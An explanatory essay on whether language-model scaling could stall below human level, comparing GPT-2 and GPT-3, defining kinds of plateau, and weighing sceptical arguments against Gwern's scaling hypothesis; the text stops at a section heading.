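# Capability plateaus between GPT-2 and GPT-3: could scaling stop short of human level, and how could a stall be predicted in advance?

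## What changed from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and what counts as a plateau

The American AI company OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and its successor, GPT-3, in May 2020. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and with enough training it can also answer questions, translate and write. GPT-3 kept almost the same design as GPT-2 but had more than a hundred times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The pair has since served as the standard case for studying what a developer gets by making such a model bigger.

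GPT-3's results in 2020 were mixed. It could unscramble words and do three-digit arithmetic from a few examples, but it remained weak at judging whether one statement follows from another. If most abilities levelled off like that, larger models would no longer be worth their cost, perhaps well short of what people can do. Many observers had expected this to happen sooner. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the essayist Gwern recalled thinking that progress had begun to slow before GPT-3, and that by 100 billion parameters further growth might be hard to justify. GPT-3 reached 175 billion parameters with no noticeable slowdown. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which summarises a workshop on GPT-3, reports that several participants expected the trend to continue for much larger models.

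Models have since become much more capable than GPT-3. On an index that the research group Epoch AI computes from many tests, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Progress did not stop at GPT-3's level, which partly answers the question of 2020. How much of the later gain came from model size, and whether progress will stall at a higher level, are separate questions.

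### How a language model learns to predict

Before training, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT-2 has a fixed list of 50,257 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token on the list a probability of coming next. In each training step, the model does this throughout a stretch of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. This step is repeated a very large number of times. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the text itself shows which token came next.

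Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, write the probability of a whole text as a product of these predictions:

p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2, given token 1) × p(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the GPT-2 paper, speculated that during training a language model with enough capacity would learn tasks besides predicting text, because ordinary web pages contain demonstrations of them. For example, a page that quotes a French sentence and then explains it in English effectively demonstrates translation.

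Three quantities describe the size of a training run. The first is the number of parameters. Another is the number of training tokens, meaning all the text the model processes, with repeats counted each time. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, and it follows roughly from the other two. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, count two operations per parameter for each token when the model predicts (one multiplication and one addition) and four more to work out the adjustments:

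compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For GPT-3 this gives 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.14 × 10²³ operations.

The usual measure of how well a model predicts is its loss, also called log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". For each token, take the probability that the model gave to it, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results. With invented probabilities, and starting from the second word, the sum looks like this:

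| Text so far | Token that came next | Probability the model gave it | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| I really | like | 0.20 | 1.609 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.01 | 4.605 |

The three logs add up to 9.210, so the loss is 9.210 ÷ 3 = 3.07. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, or about 21.5 here. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose evenly among 21 or 22 tokens. A model that doubled all three probabilities would lower the loss by 0.69 (the natural log of 2), to 2.38, and halve the perplexity. It could not bring the loss to zero on text in general, because text can often continue in more than one reasonable way, as this example could have ended with "cheese".

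Researchers measure loss on text kept out of training. On the Penn Treebank, an old collection of newspaper text, perplexity fell from 35.8 for GPT-2 to 20.5 for GPT-3, which is equivalent to a fall in loss from 3.58 to 3.02 per word. This means GPT-3 assigned the actual next word about 1.7 times as much probability as GPT-2 did, on a geometric average.

### The two models side by side

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are both transformers, a type of neural network in which each layer uses a mechanism called attention to relate each token to the tokens before it. GPT-3 limits attention to nearby tokens in alternate layers, which saves computation. Otherwise, Brown and colleagues reused the architecture Radford and colleagues described and made it larger.

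| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Layers | 48 | 96 |
| Context window (longest input) | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Text collected | 40 GB, from 8 million web pages | about 500 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia |
| Tokens processed in training | not published | 300 billion |
| Compute | not published | 3.14 × 10²³ operations |
| Smaller versions | three, from 117 million parameters | seven, from 125 million parameters |

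The data changed in kind as well as in amount. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages linked from upvoted Reddit posts, removed Wikipedia, and filtered out most text that was not in English. For GPT-3, it took 60% of the training mix from a quality-filtered version of Common Crawl, a general archive of the web. An enlarged version of GPT-2's dataset made up 22%, and the rest came from English Wikipedia and two collections of books. The workshop report compares 570 GB of text for GPT-3 with 40 GB for GPT-2, about fourteen times as much. That comparison is loose because the 570 GB covers only the filtered web archive, and the training run used less than half of it.

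The way OpenAI tested GPT-3 drew the most attention. Researchers at the time usually fine-tuned a model, training it further on thousands of examples of one task before testing it on that task. Brown and colleagues left GPT-3's parameters unchanged and put the task into the prompt. In zero-shot testing the prompt holds only an instruction, in one-shot testing it adds one worked example, and in few-shot testing it holds as many examples as fit, typically 10 to 100. Radford and colleagues had already put pairs of English and French sentences into GPT-2's prompt to get translations, but Brown and colleagues used the method systematically and found that larger models gained more from the examples than smaller ones. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did, though they warn against treating that average as a rigorous measure.

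The form of a test can change a model's score a lot even when the model stays the same. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 answered 14.4% correctly with no examples in the prompt and 41.5% with examples. Elicitation means the prompting, tools and computing time that testers use to draw out what a model can do. Scores may therefore plateau because of the elicitation rather than because models have stopped improving.

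A direct comparison of GPT-2 with GPT-3 therefore mixes changes in size, data, input length and style of testing. For the GPT-3 paper, however, OpenAI trained eight models, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. All eight processed 300 billion tokens from the same mix, had the same context window and took the same tests. The 1.3-billion-parameter model is close enough to GPT-2 in size to stand in for it, so readers can follow an ability step by step from there to GPT-3. Because the number of tokens never varies, the series isolates the effect of size (and of the compute that comes with it) but doesn't show what more data would have done. Most of the models are two or three times larger than the one before, but the last jump, from 13 to 175 billion, is more than thirteenfold, and any ability that appears only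 after that jump has been observed in just one model.

### Four things called a plateau

People use the word "plateau" for at least four events. A *loss plateau* occurs when loss on a fixed body of text stops falling. A *task plateau* occurs when the score on one task stops rising as models grow, despite room to improve. If no room is left, the flattening is only a ceiling effect. For example, on the part of the Children's Book Test that asks for a missing noun, the two largest GPT-2 models scored 93.5% and 93.3%, while people scored 96%. A *stall* is a halt or sharp slowdown across most tasks at once, in the best models of the day, whatever methods their developers use. An *input plateau* occurs when the data, chips or money that go into training stop growing.

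An invented example shows how these come apart. Suppose that a company called Larch always has the best model in the world and releases a new one every year. Each time it publishes the model's loss, its score on crossword clues, its average score on sixty other tasks, and an index of the chips, text and money that it used. This year the figures are 2.00, 40%, 50% and 1. Here are four ways in which next year could go:

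| Next year | Loss | Crossword clues | Sixty other tasks | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss plateau only | 2.00 | 55% | 60% | 3 |
| Task plateau only | 1.90 | 40% | 60% | 3 |
| Stall only | 1.90 | 55% | 50% | 3 |
| Input plateau only | 1.90 | 55% | 60% | 1 |

In the loss plateau, Larch leaves pretraining (the next-token stage) unchanged and spends the extra money on post-training, which is everything done to a model afterwards. It might use reinforcement learning, where the model practises on problems and the training program rewards good answers. The task plateau could arise because crossword clues depend on spelling, which tokens partly hide from the model. In the stall, the new model predicts names and dates better, which lowers the loss and helps with crosswords but with little else. With flat inputs, Larch uses the same amount of text but picks better text and improves its training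 recipe.

At least two of these cases have real counterparts. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly equal pretraining losses but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied open-weight reasoning models and estimated that capability at a constant pretraining loss rose about half as fast as it did in the best such models overall. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models.

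In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public datasets and training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025, keeping the same limits on compute. At their largest budget, the newer data was worth a twelvefold increase in compute, and the newer recipes were worth a further 3.7-fold increase. That budget was about 10¹⁹ operations, roughly thirty thousand times less than GPT-3's, so the exact multiples may not hold for large models. But the direction of the result still shows that models can improve while spending stays flat.

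In 2020, Brown and colleagues raised the worry that loss could fall without abilities improving, if the lower loss came only from modelling "spurious details" of the training text. Their eight models were evidence against this, as lower loss went along with better scores on a broad range of tasks.

The choice of horizontal axis also matters. A curve plotted against model size shows the effect of making models larger, while one plotted against time reflects everything developers changed in the meantime. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the loss of the company's base models (models after pretraining only) since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. That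 rules out a plateau in loss over time at OpenAI, but it doesn't show how much each unit of compute now reduces loss, so Raschka asks for the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis.

### The human range, and predictions made in advance

Whether a plateau would fall "short of human level" depends on the task and on which humans the model is compared with. The human range on a task, from an ordinary adult to a leading expert, may be narrow, as in understanding a simple story, or very wide, as in chess. A model can be below this range on one task, within it on another and above it on a third.

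Early reports seldom measured the range of human scores. The announcement of GPT-2, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), gives at most one human score per test. On the Winograd Schema Challenge (working out what a pronoun refers to), that score is 92% or more, and GPT-2 scored 70.7%. For five tests of pure text prediction, the human score is listed as unknown. A footnote in the GPT-2 paper suggests how much the choice of person matters. Alec Radford, who had thought himself good at trivia, answered 100 questions from a set called Natural Questions from memory and got 14 right, or 17 by his own more generous count. GPT-2 scored 4.1% on that set, and GPT-3 later scored 29.9%. Judged against Radford's score, which is a weak baseline because it comes from one person and 100 questions, GPT-3 was already within the human range for trivia, though a quiz champion would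 presumably have scored much higher.

Pre-registering a forecast means publishing the prediction, how it will be measured and how it will be judged before the result exists. A pre-registered forecast of a stall might name a test, a score that no model will exceed by a certain date, the tools that testers may give the model, and the person who will judge the outcome. Without these details, a forecaster can wait for the results and then choose whichever of the four plateaus fits. In February 2019, more than a year before GPT-3, OpenAI wrote about question answering, translation and similar tasks that "we can expect performance to increase further with more compute and data". This statement falls short of pre-registration because it named no particular test, amount of improvement or date, and did not say how many tasks would have to stay flat, or how flat, to count against it.

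## The case that scaling stops below human level

People who expect larger language models to stop short of human ability give at least five reasons. Next-token prediction may be too crude a training goal. Greater size may only make existing abilities more reliable. A model that imitates people may have little left to learn once it matches them. The model's design may lack something that thinking requires. The world may run short of text and chips. Any of these could be true without the others, and each would show up first on different tasks. Sceptics usually ask whether scaling will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for a system that can do nearly all the mental work people can. A model could surpass people on many individual tasks without meeting that standard.

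### Limits of the training objective

Brown and colleagues, who developed GPT-3, gave one of the earliest warnings. They wrote in 2020 that scaling up any model like GPT-3 "may eventually run into (or could already be running into) the limits" of its pretraining objective, the quantity that training tries to reduce. For GPT-3 that quantity is the loss, which weights every token equally, regardless of its importance.

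A model can lower its loss more by slightly improving its phrasing than by learning to predict a crucial fact reliably. Suppose a model is learning to predict 200-token medical notes, in which one token, the dose, matters far more than the rest. If the model gives the correct dose a probability of 0.5, raising that to 0.99 would lower the total loss on the note by ln(0.99 ÷ 0.5), or 0.68. Lowering the loss on each of the other 199 tokens by just 0.01 would reduce the total by 1.99, almost three times as much.

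Brown and colleagues also objected that users want an assistant that acts towards a goal, while a text predictor can only treat their request as a passage to continue. They added that a model trained only on text has no experience of the physical world. GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge, although it did well on one standard test of physical common sense. Brown and colleagues concluded that pure prediction was "likely to hit limits" and would probably need to be combined with another method. They suggested learning the objective from human judgements, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and adding images.

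The best reply is that developers later did all of this. GPT-4o and o3 had about equal pretraining losses but scored far apart on a general capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. A finished model can therefore exceed the limits of pretraining. The pretraining objective may also be less of an obstacle than it looks. Once a model has learned the easy phrasing, the dose accounts for more of the remaining loss, so further training should eventually improve the model's prediction of the dose. Nobody knows how much scale that would take in general. Brown and colleagues did not say at what level progress would stop, but the weaknesses they listed include questions that an ordinary adult finds trivial.

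### More reliable, but no smarter

Nostalgebraist (2021), a pseudonymous writer who ran a GPT-based bot on Tumblr, made a more detailed case in *larger language models may disappoint you*. The essay argues that most of the advance over older language software had already happened in the smallest new models, such as the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and that greater size mainly "de-noised" what those models could do. It predicts that future models will automate routine language work but "won't be 'smart' in any way that GPT-3 is not", and that their abstract reasoning will improve but still lag behind their other abilities. Nostalgebraist wrote the essay in July 2021 and published it that November with a warning that some of its claims no longer seemed right.

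In the essay, nostalgebraist accepts much of the opposing case, agreeing that more compute and data will keep lowering the loss, perhaps all the way to the irreducible part, and that a model which predicted text perfectly would have a large share of human abilities. The dispute is about how much scale a noticeable improvement requires. Developers can make useful progress if a tenfold increase makes a model noticeably smarter, but not if it takes a hundred tenfold increases in a row. Enthusiasts believed in the faster rate because GPT-3 seemed so much smarter than GPT-2, and nostalgebraist questions whether it was.

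The main evidence comes from comparing GPT-3 with BERT-Large, a Google model about 500 times smaller. Researchers had fine-tuned BERT-Large on the same tasks that OpenAI gave to GPT-3 in prompts, and the two models scored about the same on most of them. Either prompting failed to bring out much of GPT-3's ability, or the extra size added little. The comparison isn't quite even, because BERT-Large usually saw more examples of each task.

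Prompting could not settle the matter, since a larger model may score higher only because it is better at identifying the task from the prompt. Another pseudonymous writer, janus, had found signs of this in translation. When the prompt contained no examples, GPT-3 often did not translate at all and might, for instance, produce another French phrase instead. Examples seemed to help mostly by making the task clear. So nostalgebraist preferred tests that train a model on the task itself, and compared them to putting food at the end of a maze to see what a mouse can do.

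The essay also explains why abilities should grow slowly and together. Because loss is a negative logarithm, raising the probability of a correct token from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the loss by 0.69, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers the loss by only 0.02. Training therefore puts extra capacity mostly into whatever the model does worst, so no ability should leap ahead. This matched the author's experience with the bot, which moved in steps from a model with 774 million parameters to one with 6.1 billion, with almost imperceptible changes at each step. Larger models seemed to make sense for longer, then failed as badly as before. One GPT-3 sample began with an accurate encyclopedia entry on a Harry Potter film, then described Dumbledore's death, then had Harry find him in the hospital wing, and ended with a cheerful film review. These comparisons are one reader's impression, though that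 reader had seen tens of thousands of samples.

In a comment on the essay, janus gave the strongest reply, which is that greater reliability can amount to a new ability on a long task. If a model gets each of a task's *n* steps right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *pⁿ*.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of completing 10 steps | Chance of completing 100 steps |
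|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model that only becomes less noisy, succeeding at 99% of steps instead of 90%, goes from almost never completing a 100-step task to completing it more than a third of the time.

In response, nostalgebraist admitted not having thought of this argument and said it might explain why GPT-3's arithmetic improved so abruptly. But writing a page of prose also takes hundreds of steps, and prose had improved smoothly. Many odd word choices don't spoil the rest of the text, and even small models make few that do. The effect therefore matters only for tasks where the per-step success rate is passing through the range in which small gains greatly raise the chance of completing the whole task.

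janus and nostalgebraist disagreed about what a model does when it seems to reason. In janus's experiments, GPT-3 sorted a list of five whole numbers correctly 28% of the time when given a plain instruction, 50% with ten examples, and 76% when the prompt looked like documentation for the programming language Python. janus concluded that GPT-3 could sort but didn't always use the ability. nostalgebraist suspected that it had no sorting procedure at all and was averaging over programming tutorials it had memorised. nostalgebraist also described often reasoning by proposing ideas and rejecting most of them, though other people may think differently. GPT-3 could not take back a word once it had written it. Developers now use reinforcement learning to make reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, and as a result these models do something similar to proposing and rejecting ideas.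 That fits nostalgebraist's guess that a language model would do better as part of a larger procedure. It also means that the weakness described in the essay need not hold back the best systems.

Two notes that the author added before publication weaken the essay's case. The first describes a method that trains the prompt itself. It made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size, which suggests that ordinary prompts had hidden some of the GPT models' ability. The second covers early results from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. Its organisers showed results for four tasks, and performance on two of them improved suddenly at around 100 billion parameters, although the essay had called such jumps very hard to find.

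### Nothing better to imitate

According to the imitation argument, a language model improves by learning from text written by people who write better than it does. Once it writes about as well as the best of them, the text contains few better examples, and progress should slow. A chess program that learns by playing against itself doesn't face this problem, because it doesn't learn by copying humans. On this view, it is a mistake to extend the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4 far above human level.

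In a careful version of the argument, the capability curve bends near the top of the human range, and progress then continues through other methods, probably more slowly. Some abilities are exceptions. A model trained on the work of millions of writers can contain more knowledge than any one of them, and it may work much faster. Human level also has no special significance for abilities that come from the training process rather than from imitation, such as picking up patterns in language.

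A related limit is that a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. This is plenty for recalling that 3 × 7 is 21, but probably too little for finding, in a single step, the remainder when a 352-digit number is divided by a 219-digit one. The limit is much weaker if the model can write out its working.

One reply is that predicting text can be harder than writing it. A chemist who writes up an experiment reads the result off an instrument, but a model has to predict that result from the words before it. Web pages also include tables that computer programs produced. Perfect prediction would therefore take more than human ability, as the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued. The objective leaves room for improvement above human level, but a model of practical size might not get there, since it could lower its loss in many easier ways first.

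Reinforcement learning provides a more practical reply, because when a program can check an answer, a model can learn from its own successful attempts without a better human example. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the result and a later version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Anthropic used Claude to shorten that version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Claude had no human proof to copy, but it had been through post-training, so pretraining alone might still level off near human level. If it does, the first signs should appear in work that has no answer key, such as essays and general advice, where human examples are the main guide to quality.

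### Missing parts

Other critics think a text predictor lacks something that no increase in size will supply. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in Fortune (2025) that he had long doubted that companies could reach AGI "simply by adding more and more data and GPUs" (the chips used for training), an idea investors had put about half a trillion dollars into. In a *New York Times* article that September, quoted in Mind Matters (2025), he called scaling a "speculative and unproven hypothesis".

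Critics disagree about what is missing. Marcus has long argued for combining neural networks with explicit, rule-based reasoning. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants systems to have a world model, an internal simulation of how things behave that they can use for planning. He has also used the formula *pⁿ* to argue that language models' long answers will almost always go wrong if every token carries some fixed risk of a fatal error. His conclusion differs from janus's because he assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the model can't correct itself.

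François Chollet, who created a set of visual puzzles called ARC, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, so having many skills is little evidence of intelligence. The forum post *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* similarly argues that general intelligence is "not just a large set of skills learned inefficiently", and puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well below one in a thousand. GPT-3's developers gave some support to the criticism that such models learn inefficiently, noting that GPT-3 was trained on far more text than a person reads in a lifetime.

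*A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025) puts the argument in a form that is easier to test. It predicts continued progress from pretraining with "steep diminishing returns", rather than a "plateau". The progress will be along lines that have less and less to do with general intelligence. In this account, a model can solve problems whose solutions are in its training data, and problems close to those, but may fail at a very similar task that any person with the same skill could do. The essay also predicts that reinforcement learning will not "meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification", and that models will lose track of what they are doing in long projects, as software agents did once a program became complex enough. Ruthenis expects language models to be very useful tools by the 2030s, and AGI to arrive through some other approach, probably in that decade.

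According to the essay, its other predictions might no longer hold if models "solved" mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a large step in that direction. It doesn't undermine the claim about work that is hard to check, because a computer can check a proof, and Ruthenis had expected reinforcement learning to work best where checking is easy. But the claim that models only solve problems close to those in their training data looks much weaker, unless "close" is defined broadly enough to include a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for more than 160 years.

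The best general reply to these critics is that a model can lack a mechanism and still have the ability they think depends on it. A system that learns slowly can compensate by practising in advance on far more tasks than a person ever meets. It can also look things up, run programs and check its work. This reply is weakest where there is little to practise on, such as a job at a company with unusual procedures that nobody has written down. The critics would expect a model to do worse in that job than an ordinary new employee, even if it surpassed experts in mathematics.

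Marcus and others can be right that scaling alone won't produce AGI even if AI keeps improving, because developers also change their methods. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* reports that 76% of the 475 researchers surveyed by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought it unlikely or very unlikely that adding compute and data to current models would lead to AGI. That counts against one route to AGI, but for the same reason it is weak evidence about whether a stall is coming.

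### Running out of text and chips

Scaling could also stop because developers can't get enough training text. A developer who uses a hundred times as much compute, and increases parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, needs ten times as much text. Leading models now train on tens of trillions of tokens, far more than GPT-3 did, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Another hundredfold increase in compute would require hundreds of trillions.

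Epoch AI projects that developers will exhaust the stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032, depending on the assumptions. Some leading researchers say that high-quality text has already run out. New human writing is also becoming a smaller share of the web, and by one estimate AI has produced more than half of newly published online content since January 2025. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI worked out in 2020 that their own scaling laws would have to break down at some size.

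Chips look less scarce than text. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown an estimated 3.3-fold a year since 2022, reaching the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip. At that rate it would grow a hundredfold in just under four years. No single training run can use all of it, because companies also need chips to serve their users. Growth could also falter, because one Taiwanese company makes almost every leading AI chip, and AI data centres already have a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, close to the peak demand of New York State.

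The most prominent recent warning about the supply of data and compute comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford-based project that publishes a report every five years. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the 12 main conclusions of the November 2026 edition. The first is that scaling produced the chief advances of the past five years but is "running into data and compute constraints". As a result, the frontier is moving towards reasoning and towards using more compute when a model answers.

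News coverage made the conclusions of Stanford's 100-year AI study sound more final than they were. In *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, Constantin (2026) explains that the study panel sees a shortage of new, high-quality data and finds the compute for frontier models too expensive. The panel expects developers to turn to better algorithms and more compact models, and to let those models reason for longer. But the last of its 12 conclusions is that, if the current pace continues, the next five years should be as surprising as the last five. The panel describes a plateau in inputs and a change of method, but does not forecast that capabilities will stall, either below human level or above it.

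One of the two main ways developers can get around a shortage of text is to make better use of the text they have. Patel and Han found that this helps small models a great deal. Stanford HAI gives the example of Olmo 3.1 Think, a model with 32 billion parameters whose developers focused on removing duplicates and selecting good text. It says the model performs comparably on several tests to Grok 4, which has about 3 trillion parameters. That overstates the similarity on at least one test, a mathematics competition for high-school students, where Stanford HAI's chart shows 78.1% for Olmo 3 and 92.7% for Grok 4.

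The other way is to train on synthetic text, which is written by models. For pretraining, Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that synthetic text can fully replace the missing human text. Mixing synthetic and human text can make training five to ten times faster, but the finished model is no better than one trained on human text alone. In post-training, synthetic data does improve models, including their reasoning. A text shortage is therefore more likely to slow pretraining than to stop progress.

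A slowdown caused by running out of text could come below or above human level, because the amount of text available doesn't depend on how capable the models are. It would probably first affect subjects with little written material, such as languages with few speakers and specialised trades.

### Where each argument puts the stop

Few of these writers name a level or a first task, so several entries in this table are inferences from their reasons.

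| Argument | Where progress would stop | Tasks that would show it first |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is too crude | Below the human range, if developers use prediction alone | Physical common sense; acting towards a goal |
| Size only adds reliability | Within the range for routine writing, below it for abstract reasoning | Reasoning that the training text doesn't already contain |
| Nothing better to imitate | Near the top of the range, with slower progress afterwards | Essays, advice and other work without an answer key |
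| Missing parts | Below the range on new or long tasks, possibly above it elsewhere | Learning a new job from few examples; long, messy projects |
| Inputs run out | Anywhere, depending on when it happens | Subjects with little written material |

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the best-known critics of scaling, now hold a position that doesn't fit any of these rows. The two computer scientists once wrote that there was "virtually no chance" of scaling alone leading to AGI. In 2025, their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, took a broader view and compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society and still count as normal technologies. By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, were calling advanced AI a transformative technology that could benefit society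 broadly. They expect the main limit on its effects to be how fast people and organisations can change, rather than the models themselves.

So the effects of AI could level off while the models kept improving. Anyone looking for a stall in economic statistics could then mistake slow adoption for a limit on the technology. Constantin reports that the AI100 panel found AI's economic impact does not yet show in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. Slow adoption would explain that finding, but so would models that were less useful than their test scores suggest.

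## The case that scaling carries on through human level

People who expect no stall think loss will keep falling as models grow. Those who accept the scaling hypothesis also think a model can reach a very low loss only by understanding what it reads. The others think nobody can tell in advance which ability will appear at which loss.

### Why lower loss should require understanding

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern makes the strong claim that once developers have a design that works at any size, they can train ever larger networks on varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data. In November 2026, Pachocki made the milder claim that the many methods of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

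Gwern's argument starts from what a model learns as its loss falls. The essay measures loss in bits per character, where one bit is the loss from guessing between two equally likely options. An untrained model that gives equal probability to 256 possible characters has a loss of 8 bits per character.

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned by then |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| About 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
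| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, and how punctuation works |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to appear near each other |
| About 2 | Enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | Enough to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | Gwern's figure for people doing the same task |

Near the bottom of this table, a large gain in understanding barely changes the loss. Take the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream." A model that has learned nothing about names gives "he" and "she" equal probability, which adds one bit to its loss. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, that is about 0.014 bits per character, yet any reader would notice the wrong pronoun. Gwern estimates that if a story calls someone alive and then, ten sentences later, dead, the mistake adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. Once a model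 has learned spelling, grammar and common phrases, most of the loss it can still remove comes from errors of this kind. Gwern therefore writes that "the last bits are deepest", and that to predict every text as well as a person could, a model would also have to understand it.

A model might lower its loss by memorising instead of learning general methods. Gwern argues that memorising works best early in training and later falls behind. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space a general method of addition would need, so at first it stores the common ones. But there are a million ways to pair two whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a large body of text keeps supplying sums the network hasn't stored. Eventually the general method predicts more of the text in less space, and the network may switch to it quite suddenly.

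Gwern did not find this reasoning convincing by itself and likened it to proofs that some simple algorithm can solve any problem, given a computer larger than the universe. Gwern also shared several of the sceptics' worries, such as that text might run short or that the design's performance might level off too early.

### Why GPT-3 counted as evidence

GPT-3 persuaded Gwern because it was a test that the hypothesis could have failed. It was ten times larger than Microsoft's Turing-NLG, one of the models whose results had made Gwern expect a slowdown, and its loss still fell close to a simple curve that also described much smaller models:

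loss ≈ 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is compute in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations each). GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of 1.73. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by about 0.9. A model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would reach a loss of about 1.24, which Gwern thought would still be short of human level.

Gwern saw two more reasons for confidence. GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Training it had taken only about twice the compute that OpenAI estimated for AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, so developers could afford to scale much further.

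The essay overstates the improvement. It puts GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at 1.73, and concludes that GPT-3 halved it. But the first figure uses base-2 logarithms and the second uses natural ones. With natural logarithms for both, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the fall was closer to a quarter, and even that compares results on different texts. The essay's claim that the curve had not bent still holds. That was real evidence against people who had expected it to bend by then, but it couldn't show how far the curve would continue. Aircraft speeds rose for decades and then stopped rising in the 1970s, as processor clock speeds did in the 2000s, and in neither case could the end of the rise be predicted from the trend line.

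### A smooth curve made of many S-curves

Scores on single tasks often jump or stay flat while the loss falls smoothly. Gwern suggested in 2021 that this happens because the loss curve is the sum of hundreds or thousands of S-shaped curves, one for each thing a model can learn. Each ability stays near zero while the model is too small, rises steeply over some range of sizes, and flattens once the model has mastered it. Because these rises happen at different sizes, they average out in the total loss.

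An invented example with four skills shows the effect. Skills A, B and C follow identical S-curves, each starting at ten times the scale of the one before. This kind of model can never learn skill D.

| Compute | Skill A | Skill B | Skill C | Skill D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10× | 50% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| 100× | 98% | 50% | 2% | 0% | 38% |
| 1,000× | 100% | 98% | 50% | 0% | 62% |
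| 10,000× | 100% | 100% | 98% | 0% | 75% |

The average climbs fairly steadily, although each skill that improves does so within about two steps. A tester who stopped at 10× would find C and D equally flat, and could not tell that C would soon rise and D never would. If a developer skipped from 10× to 1,000×, B would seem to appear suddenly. Something similar may have happened in the GPT-3 series, where the largest model was more than thirteen times the size of the next largest.

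Learning any one of these skills would barely change the loss. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model that learns to add raises its probability for those tokens from 0.01 to 0.9. The loss on each of them falls by ln(90), or about 4.5, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.000045. A thousand skills with the same effect, learned one after another, would lower the loss by 0.045, and the curve would look smooth.

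Gwern presented this as a belief, and it fits the jumpy scores but doesn't prove that the loss has such a structure. It also gives optimists only limited support, because a smooth past shows that new abilities have kept arriving but not whether more will follow. In the table, the average slows at the end because the model has run out of skills it can learn. Gwern likewise argued that progress in technology generally stops if the next S-curve doesn't appear.

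### Would a stop just below human level be a coincidence?

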